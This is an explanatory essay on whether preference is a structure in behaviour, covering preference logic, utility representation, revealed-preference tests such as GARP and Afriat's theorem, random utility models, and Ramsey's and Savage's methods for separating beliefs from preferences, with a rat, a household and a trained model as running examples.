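# Preference without language: whether it is a structure in behaviour, and how values are read from what a system does

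## What does it mean to say that something prefers one thing to another?

A preference is a comparison between options from the chooser's standpoint. A person may prefer tea to coffee, a family the sea to the mountains, and a rat sugar water to plain water. Economists use the concept to explain what people and firms buy, and philosophers use it in theories of rational choice and of what makes a life go well. Biologists apply it to animals, and computer scientists apply it to trained models, which are programs that get their behaviour from fitting to data instead of from hand-written rules. Investigators often offer a system options, observe which one it takes, and record a ranking without asking the system anything.

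People disagree about what a preference is. On one view, it is just a chooser's ordering of options, and any system whose behaviour takes the right form can have one. On rival views, it is a state of mind, so a rat may have preferences while a household or a program only behaves as if it had them.

Three invented systems each choose among options labelled A, B and C. A rat has two levers, and the experimenter varies which two of three drinks they deliver: sugar water (A), plain water (B) or salt water (C). A household chooses its summer holiday from a fortnight at the sea (A), a week in the mountains (B) or staying at home (C). A trained model receives two tasks at a time and does one, with the tasks drawn from writing a story (A), summarising a report (B) and sorting a list (C). All three systems take A over B, B over C, and A over C.

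### The relation and its properties

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations that belong to an agent, either an individual or a collective. Logicians usually begin with weak preference, x ≽ y, which means that x is at least as good as y. Two further relations follow from it:

- Strict preference, x ≻ y: x is at least as good as y, and y is not at least as good as x.
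- Indifference, x ~ y: each is at least as good as the other.

The household is indifferent between the sea and the mountains if it would swap either for the other and would pay nothing extra either way. Indifference holds in both directions. Strictly preferring one option to another rules out both strictly preferring the second to the first and being indifferent between them. Most writers treat these rules as part of what "strict preference" and "indifference" mean.

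A preference is always among a stated set of options, which normally exclude each other. "She prefers a dog to a cat" is vague until we know whether she could have both. How the options are described also matters. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) discusses the philosopher Johanna Thoma's case of someone who drinks coffee one day for the taste and tea the next day to stay calm for a meeting. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", her preference has reversed. If they are "coffee on a quiet day", "tea before a meeting" and so on, one steady ranking covers both days. An investigator who describes the options too coarsely will therefore find inconsistency where there is none. But with fine enough descriptions, almost any reversal can be explained away.

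Two more properties turn a set of comparisons into a ranking. One is completeness, which means that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. People's preferences are often incomplete, and the Stanford entry distinguishes three kinds of gap. In the first, the person has a settled ranking but has not yet worked out what it is. In the second, she could settle the matter in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. In the third, the options resist comparison altogether, as when somebody cannot say whether the loss of the Giza pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. This third kind of gap is different from indifference. If the household is indifferent between sea and mountains, adding a free dinner to either one should make the household prefer it. If the household has no ranking of the two, it may still have none after the dinner is added.

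Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The best-known argument for it is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can begin again. The argument assumes that she can also rank combinations of stamps and money. It also assumes that each swap is still worth some further payment to her, however much she has already paid, because she wouldn't complete the cycle if she stopped paying after the second swap.

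There is also a well-known counterexample involving 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next. Yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last, so her indifference is not transitive. This matters for any creature or device with limited senses, including the rat. Theorists can easily fix the problem by counting x as preferred to y only when the difference between them exceeds some threshold of discernment. Preferences then still have a structure, though a weaker one than a full ranking.

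### Whose ranking it is

"The rat prefers A to B" means that the rat ranks A above B. The preference is relative to an evaluator, the system whose ranking it is. "A is better than B", by contrast, can be a claim about the world that is true or false whoever makes it. If a rat prefers sugar water to plain water, a vet can judge that plain water is better for the rat without contradicting the rat's ranking.

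The formal properties of preference cannot show whose preferences a list records. The Stanford entry points out that impersonal betterness appears to obey the same logic as preference, so a list of options in transitive order could record the rat's preferences, the vet's opinion or the objective merits of three drinks. Telling these apart requires knowing how the list was made. If the experimenter built it from the rat's lever presses, there is at least a case for calling it the rat's. The household's list is harder to assign, because it might belong to the family as a unit or to whichever parent makes the booking.

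Preference also differs from desire, value and welfare. A desire has a single object, so the rat can want both sugar water and plain water and still prefer one of them. A value is a standard or reason for ranking options, and different values can produce the same ranking. Welfare is how well things go for the system itself. Preferences need not match it, because people also rank options out of concern for others or loyalty to a cause.

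### Rankings as numbers

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that more preferred options get higher numbers. Such a function always exists if there are finitely many options and the ranking is complete and transitive. One way to build it is to give each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. In the rat's ranking, C gets 1, B gets 2 and A gets 3. Any other numbers in the same order, such as 900 for A, 2 for B and −5 for C, would represent the ranking equally well. Economists call this utility ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters.

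Some rankings cannot take this form. Suppose an evaluator compares bundles of two goods by the amount of the first good, and looks at the second only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* credit the economist Gérard Debreu with proving that no standard utility function represents such a ranking. The proof assumes that the amounts vary continuously. Each amount of the first good would then need its own interval on the number line, to leave room for different amounts of the second, and no two intervals could overlap. The number line cannot fit a separate interval for every amount in a continuum. An evaluator can therefore have consistent preferences that no standard utility function represents.

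Cardinal utility also measures the size of the gaps between options. The usual method, which Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944, uses gambles. The experimenter sets the utility of A at 1 and that of C at 0. One lever always delivers plain water, while the other delivers sugar water with probability p and salt water otherwise. The experimenter adjusts p until the rat is indifferent between the levers. The gamble has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so B, the plain water, also has a utility of p. If the rat is indifferent at p = 0.8, the step from salt water to plain water is four times the step from plain water to sugar water. If the model is indifferent at 0.5 in a matching test, its two steps are equal, although its ranking is the same as the rat's.

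The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius, so we can compare differences within one evaluator's scale but not raw values across evaluators. The rat's 0.8 for plain water and the model's 0.5 for summarising a report don't show that the rat values the water more than the model values the summary. Each number describes how the system trades one option against chances of getting the others, which requires some grasp of the odds. It does not measure an amount of pleasure.

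### From pleasure to choice

Economists originally put utility first and derived preference from it. In the 1870s Carl Menger, William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras explained the value of a commodity by the satisfaction people get from one more unit of it. Moscati (2005), in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971*, notes that Jevons wrote this utility as a cardinal function even though he granted that nobody could measure it. Around the turn of the century Vilfredo Pareto argued that economists who could not measure pleasure should only rank options, and the ranking became the basic notion, with utility as its index. Bruni and Sugden (2007), in *The road not taken*, identify this step as the one that separated economics from psychology. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen argued for removing cardinal utility altogether, but the preferences they kept were still mental evaluations.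 In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to do without mental evaluations as well, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He started from choices and imposed one restriction on them, that a buyer who selects one batch of goods over a second does not also select the second over the first. On Beck's account, he did this because utility seemed unmeasurable and left economics with a weak empirical basis. The philosopher Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, adds that the term "revealed preference", for a ranking inferred from choices, came only in 1948, and that historians now doubt whether Samuelson ever meant to abolish the mental notion.

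### The structural claim

Only creatures that feel can have pleasure, but anything that selects among options can produce a record of choices. This allows for the structural claim that a system has preferences if its behaviour has the right ordered form, whatever the system is made of and whether or not it has language. The claim combines three theses: that having preferences is a matter of form, that the form is found in choices, and that the system's material does not matter. Evidence against one of these may not refute the others.

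The thesis about form is that preference has a characteristic formal structure. Preference logic studies this structure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the field's foundations to Sören Halldén and Georg Henrik von Wright. To test the thesis on a given system, one collects its choices and checks whether any ranking fits them, which economists make exact with consistency axioms. Suppose the rat steadily took drink A over B, B over C, and C over A. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number for length could mean, and he thought the same of "preferred to". By his standard the rat would have no preferences among the three drinks. Guala is more permissive, and attributes intransitive preferences to a hiring committee whose majority votes run in a circle.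 A single stable cycle could therefore refute the structural claim on Davidson's version but not on Guala's, which needs some other account of which behaviour would fail to count as preference.

According to the thesis about choice, having the profile consists in how the system chooses or would choose. "Would choose" is essential because the rat may prefer sugar water to salt water although nobody has offered it that pair, just as salt in a dry jar is soluble although it has never dissolved. Guala also compares preference to solubility to explain what kind of property it is. The thesis therefore lets an experimenter make predictions. An experimenter who knows that the rat takes A over B and B over C can predict its choice between A and C, then offer it that pair. The experimenter can also raise the number of presses required for sugar water and find the point at which the rat changes levers.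 Guala regards systematic shifts of this kind as the reason for saying that mice and crabs genuinely have preferences.

Defining preference in terms of choice faces two difficulties. First, what a system would choose depends on what it takes the options to be, so its choices alone may not determine how it ranks them. Second, people have preferences about things they cannot choose between, such as which lottery prize they win. A defender can reply that they would choose the larger prize if they could, but this reply is less convincing when the preference is about, say, the layout of Paradise. The second difficulty is more serious for behaviourists, who hold that a preference is nothing beyond the pattern of choice, than for mentalists, who hold that it is a state underlying the pattern.

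The thesis about material is that whether a system has preferences does not depend on what it is made of, whether it has language or whether it can introspect. Guala's best illustration is Tony, who once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and later refuses it three times, first from a gut feeling, then because he remembers the illness and thinks it over, and finally out of habit, without thinking. The mechanism differs each time, but it still seems right to say that he has one preference throughout. If the mechanism can vary that much within one person, it is hard to see why a different mechanism in a rat or a robot should rule out its having preferences. Guala likens preference to force in physics, an abstract concept that covers gravity and electromagnetism although each needs its own theory.

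Economists already apply their theory this widely. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) mentions firms and non-human animals among the agents to which they sometimes apply it. This is weak evidence that all these agents have preferences, since a theory can fit a system that lacks what the theory describes. Functionalists, who define a mental state by the role it plays, would call the rat's preference and the model's preference the same kind of state if both play the same role. They can therefore accept the thesis about material while denying that a pattern of choice is all there is to a preference. Other mentalists reject the thesis. They hold that only humans and perhaps the higher animals have preferences, and that machines, plants and institutions can make perfectly ordered choices without preferring anything. A longer record of choices from the household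 or the model would not change their view, because they already accept that the record may be orderly.

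## When do choices fit a ranking?

Before asking whether a record of choices amounts to a preference, we have to check that the choices fit a ranking. This is easy with three drinks and two levers, because the experimenter can offer every pair of drinks and check whether the results are consistent. It is harder when the options are quantities. A shopper with ten pounds can buy countless combinations of goods, and a record of purchases covers only a few of them. Economists designed their tests for this situation, and the tests suit any system that must give up some of one thing to get more of another.

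Suppose the rat has ten lever presses to use in each session on sips of sugar water and plain water. The experimenter sets how many presses a sip of each drink requires and changes these numbers from day to day. On Monday a sip of sugar water requires one press and a sip of plain water requires two. The rat chooses two sips of sugar water and four of plain water, written (2, 4), which uses all ten presses. On Tuesday the requirements are swapped and the rat chooses (4, 2), which again uses all ten.

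These choices contradict each other. On Monday the rat could have had (4, 2) for eight presses and used the remaining two to get two more sips of sugar water, making (6, 2). It took (2, 4) instead, so (2, 4) is at least as good for the rat as (6, 2). If more drink is better than less, (6, 2) is better than (4, 2), so the rat prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2). On Tuesday (2, 4) would have taken only eight presses, and by the same reasoning the rat prefers (4, 2) to (2, 4).

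The argument depends on the assumption that more is better, or something like it. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles of goods could buy anything at any price, so without a further assumption every record of purchases fits some ranking. Economists usually assume local non-satiation, which means that close to any bundle there is another that the buyer likes more.

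### From the weak axiom to the generalized axiom

A purchase of bundle x reveals a preference for x over y if the buyer could have afforded y at the time. In 1938 Samuelson proposed that no two purchases should reveal opposite preferences, a restriction economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. The rat's choices violate this axiom.

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a longer circle. The household in this table spends £4 a week on apples, bread and cheese:

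| Week | Prices of apples, bread, cheese | Basket bought | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | Cost of basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1, £2, £3 | 1: apples and cheese | £4 | £3 | £5 |
| 2 | £3, £1, £2 | 2: apples and bread | £5 | £4 | £3 |
| 3 | £2, £3, £1 | 3: bread and cheese | £3 | £5 | £4 |

No two of these purchases contradict each other, because in every pair the household could not afford one basket when it bought the other. Yet together they rank basket 1 above basket 2, basket 2 above basket 3, and basket 3 above basket 1. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 rules out such circles, whatever their length. With only two goods, such a circle cannot arise unless two of the purchases contradict each other, so checking pairs of purchases is enough.

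The strong axiom is too strict about ties. If each drink takes one press, a rat that is indifferent between (4, 6) and (6, 4) may take one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The rat could have had either on both days, so the strong axiom counts this as a circle. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, allows it. Write x R y if the buyer took x when y cost no more, and x P y if y cost strictly less. GARP forbids any chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₙ in which xₙ P x₁, so a circle violates it only if at least one link is strict. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces the condition to Sydney Afriat, who called it cyclical consistency in 1967, and the name GARP to Hal Varian in 1982.

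In 1966 Marcel Richter proved a similar result that doesn't require prices. It applies to choices from any collection of menus, such as sets of levers offered to a rat or lists of tasks offered to a model. In his version, x R y means that the system found x acceptable when y was on the menu, and x P y means that it also found y unacceptable there. If y P x never holds when a chain of R links runs from x to y, then some complete and transitive ranking puts exactly the acceptable options at the top of every menu. To check this, the investigator has to know every option the system would have accepted from each menu, but a single lever press shows only one.

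### What Afriat's theorem proves

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the observer knows what a buyer would purchase at every possible price. Nobody has such a record. Afriat's theorem deals with a finite list of purchases, in which the buyer took bundle xᵗ at prices pᵗ on occasion t. It says that the following four statements are equivalent:

- Some locally non-satiated ranking fits the record.
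- The record satisfies GARP.
- There are numbers uᵗ, and numbers λᵗ greater than zero, such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of occasions s and t.
- Some utility function fits the record that is continuous, increases with every good, and is concave (so that mixtures are at least as good as the average of what goes into them).

The term pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) is how much more bundle xˢ would have cost than xᵗ on occasion t. Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret uᵗ as the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λᵗ as the utility of one more unit of income on that occasion. The inequality then means that the utility of any other bundle in the record can exceed uᵗ by at most its extra cost multiplied by λᵗ.

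The rat's choices cannot satisfy the inequalities. On Monday, Tuesday's bundle would have taken two fewer presses than the one the rat chose, so u(Tue) ≤ u(Mon) − 2λ(Mon). On Tuesday, Monday's bundle would have taken two fewer presses, so u(Mon) ≤ u(Tue) − 2λ(Tue). Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ(Mon) + λ(Tue)), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

If Monday's purchase is instead (8, 1), which also costs ten presses, it still reveals a preference over (4, 2), which would have cost eight. But (8, 1) would have cost seventeen on Tuesday, so choosing (4, 2) that day does not contradict this preference. The inequalities become u(Tue) ≤ u(Mon) − 2λ(Mon) and u(Mon) ≤ u(Tue) + 7λ(Tue). Both hold when each λ is 1, u(Tue) is 0 and u(Mon) is 2.

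Afriat's method turns these numbers into a utility function. For each occasion, take uᵗ and add λᵗ times the extra cost of a bundle at that day's prices, and then let the utility of the bundle be the smallest of the results. For x sips of sugar water and y of plain water this gives

U(x, y) = the smaller of x + 2y − 8 and 2x + y − 10.

Every combination the rat could choose on Monday satisfies x + 2y ≤ 10 and so has a utility of at most 2, which (8, 1) reaches. Every combination it could choose on Tuesday has a utility of at most 0, which (4, 2) reaches. The function therefore fits both choices.

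A buyer who maximises an increasing utility function will obviously satisfy GARP. More surprisingly, the theorem shows that any finite record of purchases that satisfies GARP could have come from a buyer maximising such a function. Isaiah Andrews writes in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that no further test of the same data could reject a record that passes. The function can also be assumed to be continuous and concave, because no finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets could show otherwise for a buyer who satisfies GARP.

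The theorem allows more than one utility function. In the rat's case, u(Mon) could be anything from 2 to 7 without changing the λs, and each value gives a different function. The theorem doesn't show that the rat computes any of them. It does provide a way to predict new choices from old ones, which is how economists now use such functions, according to Beck. Those predictions can fail, and a record that satisfies GARP today may violate it after one more purchase.

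Consistent choices can also fail the test when goods come only in whole units. Imagine a buyer who has £3 to spend each time and cares only about the total number of items. She buys one pear when pears cost £3 and plums £2, and one plum when pears cost £2 and plums £3. Each time she could have had the other fruit for less, so she violates GARP. But she could never have afforded two items, and the pound she would have saved was useless to her. The problem disappears if she can spend the change on something divisible that she wants. The rat's original contradiction does not depend on whole units, since its two spare presses would have bought two whole sips.

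### Measuring the size of a failure

Real records often break GARP, and a pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish a small mistake from complete disorder. In 1973 Afriat proposed an efficiency index to measure how serious the failure is. It counts a bundle as passed over only if it cost no more than e times what the buyer spent, where e is a number between 0 and 1. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the index is the highest e at which no forbidden chain remains. In the rat's original record, each rejected bundle required eight presses out of ten, so the comparisons stop being strict at e = 0.8, which is the index. The household's index is 0.75.

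One interpretation is that the rat behaves like a maximiser who wastes up to a fifth of its presses. Another, which Dziewulski and colleagues describe, is that the chooser can't distinguish options that are close in value. The coffee drinker who can't taste one extra grain of sugar would score lower on the index even though nothing is wrong with her reasoning.

The index depends on the worst violation, so somebody who makes a single bad mistake can score lower than somebody who makes small mistakes all the time. Other measures count the choices in the largest consistent set, or calculate how much a trader could profit from the inconsistencies. A trader could buy (2, 4) at Tuesday's prices for eight presses and sell it to the rat on Monday for ten, then do the reverse with (4, 2), for a total profit of four presses. Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails, when a rejected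 bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. He proves that this has probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range.

The score at which a buyer starts to count as having a ranking is set by convention. Varian suggested 0.95, and many researchers report results against that figure.

### Passing because the test was easy

Suppose the rat takes (4, 3) on Monday and (3, 4) on Tuesday. Each bundle required ten presses on the day the rat took it, and the record satisfies GARP with an index of 1. But each would have required eleven presses on the other day. The rat never turned down either bundle for the other, so the record could not have revealed a contradiction between them. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes more generally that when choices do not link one bundle to another, there is always another preference that fits the choices and ranks the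 two bundles the other way.

The value of a pass therefore depends on how likely a chooser without preferences would be to fail. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed estimating this likelihood by simulating choosers that pick a random point on each budget line. In the rat's two sessions, a random chooser contradicts itself only if it takes fewer than 3⅓ sips of sugar water on Monday and fewer than 3⅓ sips of plain water on Tuesday. It could take anywhere from zero to ten sips of each, so each event has a probability of one third, and the probability of both is one ninth. A random chooser would pass eight times out of nine, so a pass is very little evidence that the rat has preferences.

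Bronars built on a 1962 result by Gary Becker. Economists had taken it as a sign of rational choice that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Becker proved that random choice has the same effect. If every point on the budget line is equally likely, a chooser spends half its income on each good on average. With ten presses, that means an average of five sips of a drink that takes one press per sip and two and a half of a drink that takes two. Average demand falls as the price rises solely because of the budget.

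The averages of random choosers can even pass GARP. Many rats choosing at random would take (5, 2.5) on average on Monday and (2.5, 5) on Tuesday, the same bundles that a single rat would take if it maximised the product of the two quantities. An investigator who pooled the records could therefore fit a utility function to a colony in which no rat had a ranking. For the structural claim, a sensible response to price is thus weak evidence of preference, and the record should come from the system whose preferences are in question.

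### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a much harder test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each subject made 25 choices online. In each round, the subject chose a point on a line showing possible ways to divide points between a blue account and a red one. The computer drew a new line at random each round, so the exchange rate between the accounts kept changing. It then selected one account, with equal odds, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it chose one round and paid the subject a euro for every four points.

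Someone choosing at random is unlikely to satisfy GARP across 25 budget lines that cross each other many times. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers, and every one of them violated it. The random choosers had an average efficiency index of 0.659, against 0.881 for the real subjects. Just under 23% of the subjects had no violations, and 45% scored above Varian's threshold of 0.95. Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, reported a median of 0.930, but a quarter of the subjects scored below about 0.81, and a tenth scored below about 0.68, which is about as low as the average random chooser or lower.

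Subjects with more income or education scored higher on consistency, and younger subjects scored higher than older ones. Household wealth was 15–19% greater when the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher, even after Choi and colleagues controlled for income, education and occupation. They take this as evidence that the test measures an ability people use outside the laboratory. The correlation supports that interpretation, but some unmeasured trait could help people with both the test and saving.

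William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry tried a simpler version in 2001 with children, who picked from short lists of snacks and drinks. Seven-year-olds frequently contradicted themselves, though less often than random choosers would, and eleven-year-olds were about as consistent as university students. It is more natural to say that young children who fail GARP have preferences and apply them less reliably than to say that they have none.

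Choi and colleagues list several ways in which people with preferences might break GARP. They may miscalculate or click on the wrong point. They may be swayed by how a problem is presented, or something the experimenter did not record may change what they want between rounds. They may also follow a simple rule to save effort, which can make their choices either break GARP or satisfy it. Somebody who always puts everything in the blue account will score a perfect 1 because her choices maximise blue points, even when the same budget would buy twice as many points in the red account, which is just as likely to pay. Choices satisfy GARP if they fit some ranking, however foolish, and that ranking may reflect the rule more than what the person wants.

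A perfect score also reveals little about how a system chooses. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) reports that the worm, which has 302 neurons, satisfied GARP. GPT-3.5, an early language model, scored above 0.99 on two-good budgets. Katzen and colleagues stress that such consistency neither requires nor demonstrates reasoning.

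### When the same choice comes out differently

GARP makes no allowance for random error in choices. Animals and people waver, and a rat that takes A over B on six trials in ten takes B over A on the other four. A strict test counts this as a contradiction, but the rat might have a stable ranking and sometimes make errors in acting on it.

Random utility models allow for this. In the simplest kind, each option has a fixed utility, a random amount is added to each on every trial, and the system takes whichever total is higher. If the random amounts follow a particular bell-like curve, known as the Gumbel distribution, the result is the logit formula:

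P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

Options with equal utility each win half the time. With a utility gap of 1, the better option wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 it wins 95%. These utilities are cardinal, but they are measured in units of the noise in the choices. A rat that chooses A over B 95% of the time may like A much more, or may like it slightly more and make few mistakes. The formula cannot distinguish between these two cases.

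Suppose that over many trials A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C only 55% of the time. The majority choice in each pair fits the order A, B, C, so the record satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that A beat C at least half the time. It fails strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that A beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Under the logit formula, a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.41, so the gap between A and C should be about 0.81, and A should beat C about 69% of the time.

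Changing the shape of the noise won't make the model fit as long as the chance of winning depends only on the gap in utility and rises with it. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two, so it cannot be smaller than either. Such a record can arise when some pairs are easier to compare than others. Suppose the household picks the sea and the mountains equally often. A free dinner would always decide between two identical seaside holidays, but adding it to the seaside holiday might barely change the even split between sea and mountains. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the sea with dinner to beat the mountains every time. The household's choices are reasonable, so a failure of this condition is poor evidence that a system has no preferences.

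The failure counts against one fixed ranking with uniform noise. Dziewulski and colleagues use a broader definition of a random utility model, in which the chooser draws a new, complete utility function for each choice. Under this model, a rat that ranks the drinks A, B, C on 55% of trials, C, B, A on 35%, B, C, A on 5% and C, A, B on 5% would produce exactly the observed percentages. The rat's ranking then varies between trials, and it is unclear which of the four an investigator should call the rat's own.

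The percentages alone might not justify so much interpretation. If the experimenter offers each pair 100 times, a difference of five percentage points between two win rates could easily be due to chance. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 800 trials per pair, and over that many trials a real rat's choices may change because it gets full, gets bored or learns something new about the drinks.

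## Can preferences be read from choices without knowing beliefs?

The tests so far assume that the chooser knows what each option is: the rat knows which lever delivers sugar water, and the shopper knows what is in the basket. Without this assumption, two people with opposite preferences can make the same choice. In Guala's example, Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, believes both are open, and goes there too. An observer who saw only where they ate would conclude that they have the same taste in restaurants.

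A mistaken belief can also make someone seem to have a preference that they don't have. Beck discusses a case of Thoma's in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what she eats next. Beliefs about other people can mislead an observer too. In Guala's example, Tony and Vincent both give nothing towards the neighbourhood Christmas fair, Tony because he expects nobody else to give, though he is sorry that there will be no fair, and Vincent because he hates Christmas fairs.

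An observer can't establish someone's preferences from a record of their choices without also knowing what the person believed, so preferences aren't just patterns of choice. Philosophers call this the argument from belief. Guala explains that Samuelson could ignore the problem because his theory covered only choices without risk, made by consumers with perfect information.

An observer needs to know someone's beliefs to infer their preferences from their choices, but can't work out the beliefs first, because inferring those from choices requires knowing the preferences. Only an observer who already knows that Tony prefers Vesuvio can treat his walking into Bella Napoli as evidence that he thinks Vesuvio is closed. The best-known solution is to collect enough choices to infer beliefs and preferences together.

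### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey described a method for reading preferences from choices without knowing beliefs first in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". It uses gambles of the form "X if p is true, Y if it is not". For example, a competition might offer holidays as prizes to a household that prefers the sea to the mountains and the mountains to staying at home.

1. Find an event that the household thinks has an even chance. The organiser offers "the sea if a coin lands heads, home if it lands tails" and the same gamble with the prizes swapped. If the household thought heads more likely, it would want the better prize on heads. If it is indifferent, it thinks heads and tails equally likely.
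2. Use the coin to measure utility. Suppose the household is indifferent between the mountains for certain and "the sea if heads, home if tails". The mountains must then lie exactly halfway between the other two, so if the sea is 1 and home is 0, the mountains are 0.5. If the household would equally happily swap a week in Paris for "the sea if heads, the mountains if tails", Paris is 0.75.
3. Use the utilities to measure other beliefs. Suppose the household is indifferent between Paris and "the sea if the local football team wins on Saturday, home if it does not". If q is its degree of belief in a win, the gamble is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q. Paris is worth 0.75, so the household is 75% confident of a win.

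MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, give the general rule behind the second step. If someone is indifferent between "W if heads, Z if tails" and "X if heads, Y if tails", then U(W) + U(Z) = U(X) + U(Y), because the two equal probabilities cancel out. This means U(W) − U(X) = U(Y) − U(Z), so each such indifference shows that two gaps in utility are equal, and a series of them produces a scale.

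Unlike the von Neumann and Morgenstern method, which takes the odds as given, Ramsey's method infers the odds the chooser has in mind, but it needs a proposition that the chooser doesn't care about for its own sake. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral, and *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes how he used evidence from preferences to identify them. The coin toss usually qualifies. But if the household supports the football team, a win might make the seaside holiday more enjoyable, and the third step would then measure a mixture of how likely the household thinks a win is and how much it wants one. The calculations also assume that the household ranks gambles by expected utility.

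### Savage's method

Ramsey gave no full proof that his method works. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the most influential proof of a similar result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). He wanted to determine what a person prefers by their decisions, "not by response to introspective questions". He tested for indifference by adding a small bonus to one option, like the free dinner added to one of the household's holidays. He admitted that this partly begs the question, since the tester must already know what counts as a bonus.

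In Savage's theory, states of the world are whatever the chooser is unsure about and cannot control, and outcomes are what the chooser cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, going for a walk without an umbrella leads to a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains, while taking the umbrella leads to a fairly comfortable stroll either way.

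Savage first assumes that the person has a complete and transitive ranking of acts. He adds what he called the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state makes no difference to how the person ranks them. The idea is that a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrats won, should buy it without waiting for the result.

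Savage ranks outcomes by comparing constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. He assumes that learning which state is actual would not change this ranking. He then defines beliefs through bets. If a person prefers a bet that pays £10 if it rains to one that pays £10 if it snows, she thinks rain more likely than snow. Her choice must stay the same when the prize changes, because otherwise it might reflect something about the prize.

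The observer can get numerical probabilities by comparing rain with events that she considers equally likely, such as the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses. Suppose she would rather bet on rain than on getting one of 307 listed sequences, but would rather bet on getting one of 308 than on rain. Her probability of rain is then about 0.30. With her probabilities known, the observer can measure her utilities from her choices between gambles in the usual way.

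Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all his axioms, she ranks acts as if by the formula

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

which multiplies the utility of the act's outcome in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. There is only one probability function P that will do, given a utility function u that does not vary with the state, and u is fixed except for its zero and unit. If the three strolls have utilities of 10, 7 and 0, going without the umbrella is worth 10 × (1 − P(rain)), so she should take the umbrella whenever she thinks rain more than 30% likely. Seeing her take it doesn't reveal whether she is pessimistic about the weather or particularly dislikes getting wet, but her bets on rain would help to settle the question.

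Many people break the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard example, which uses 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. They then face the same choice, except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. But in each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so the sure-thing principle requires people to choose the same way both times. No combination of probabilities and utilities in Savage's formula produces this pattern. His theorem therefore can't be used to infer what these people believe or want, although they clearly have beliefs and wants.

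The assumption that outcomes keep their ranking in every state also causes difficulties. Savage imagined someone who is going on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. She prefers the bathing suit, but would change her mind if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage answered that the outcomes are things like swimming with friends, or sitting on the beach with a new racket while everybody else swims, rather than the suit and the racket themselves.

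With such full descriptions, the person has to rank constant acts that nobody could offer her, such as having a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability* treats including such acts as a severe weakness in a theory that claims to be behaviouristic. An experimenter could ask a person, but not a rat, to imagine an impossible act. Gaifman and Liu (2018) reduced the problem in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, obtains essentially Savage's result with only two constant acts.

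### What bets leave open

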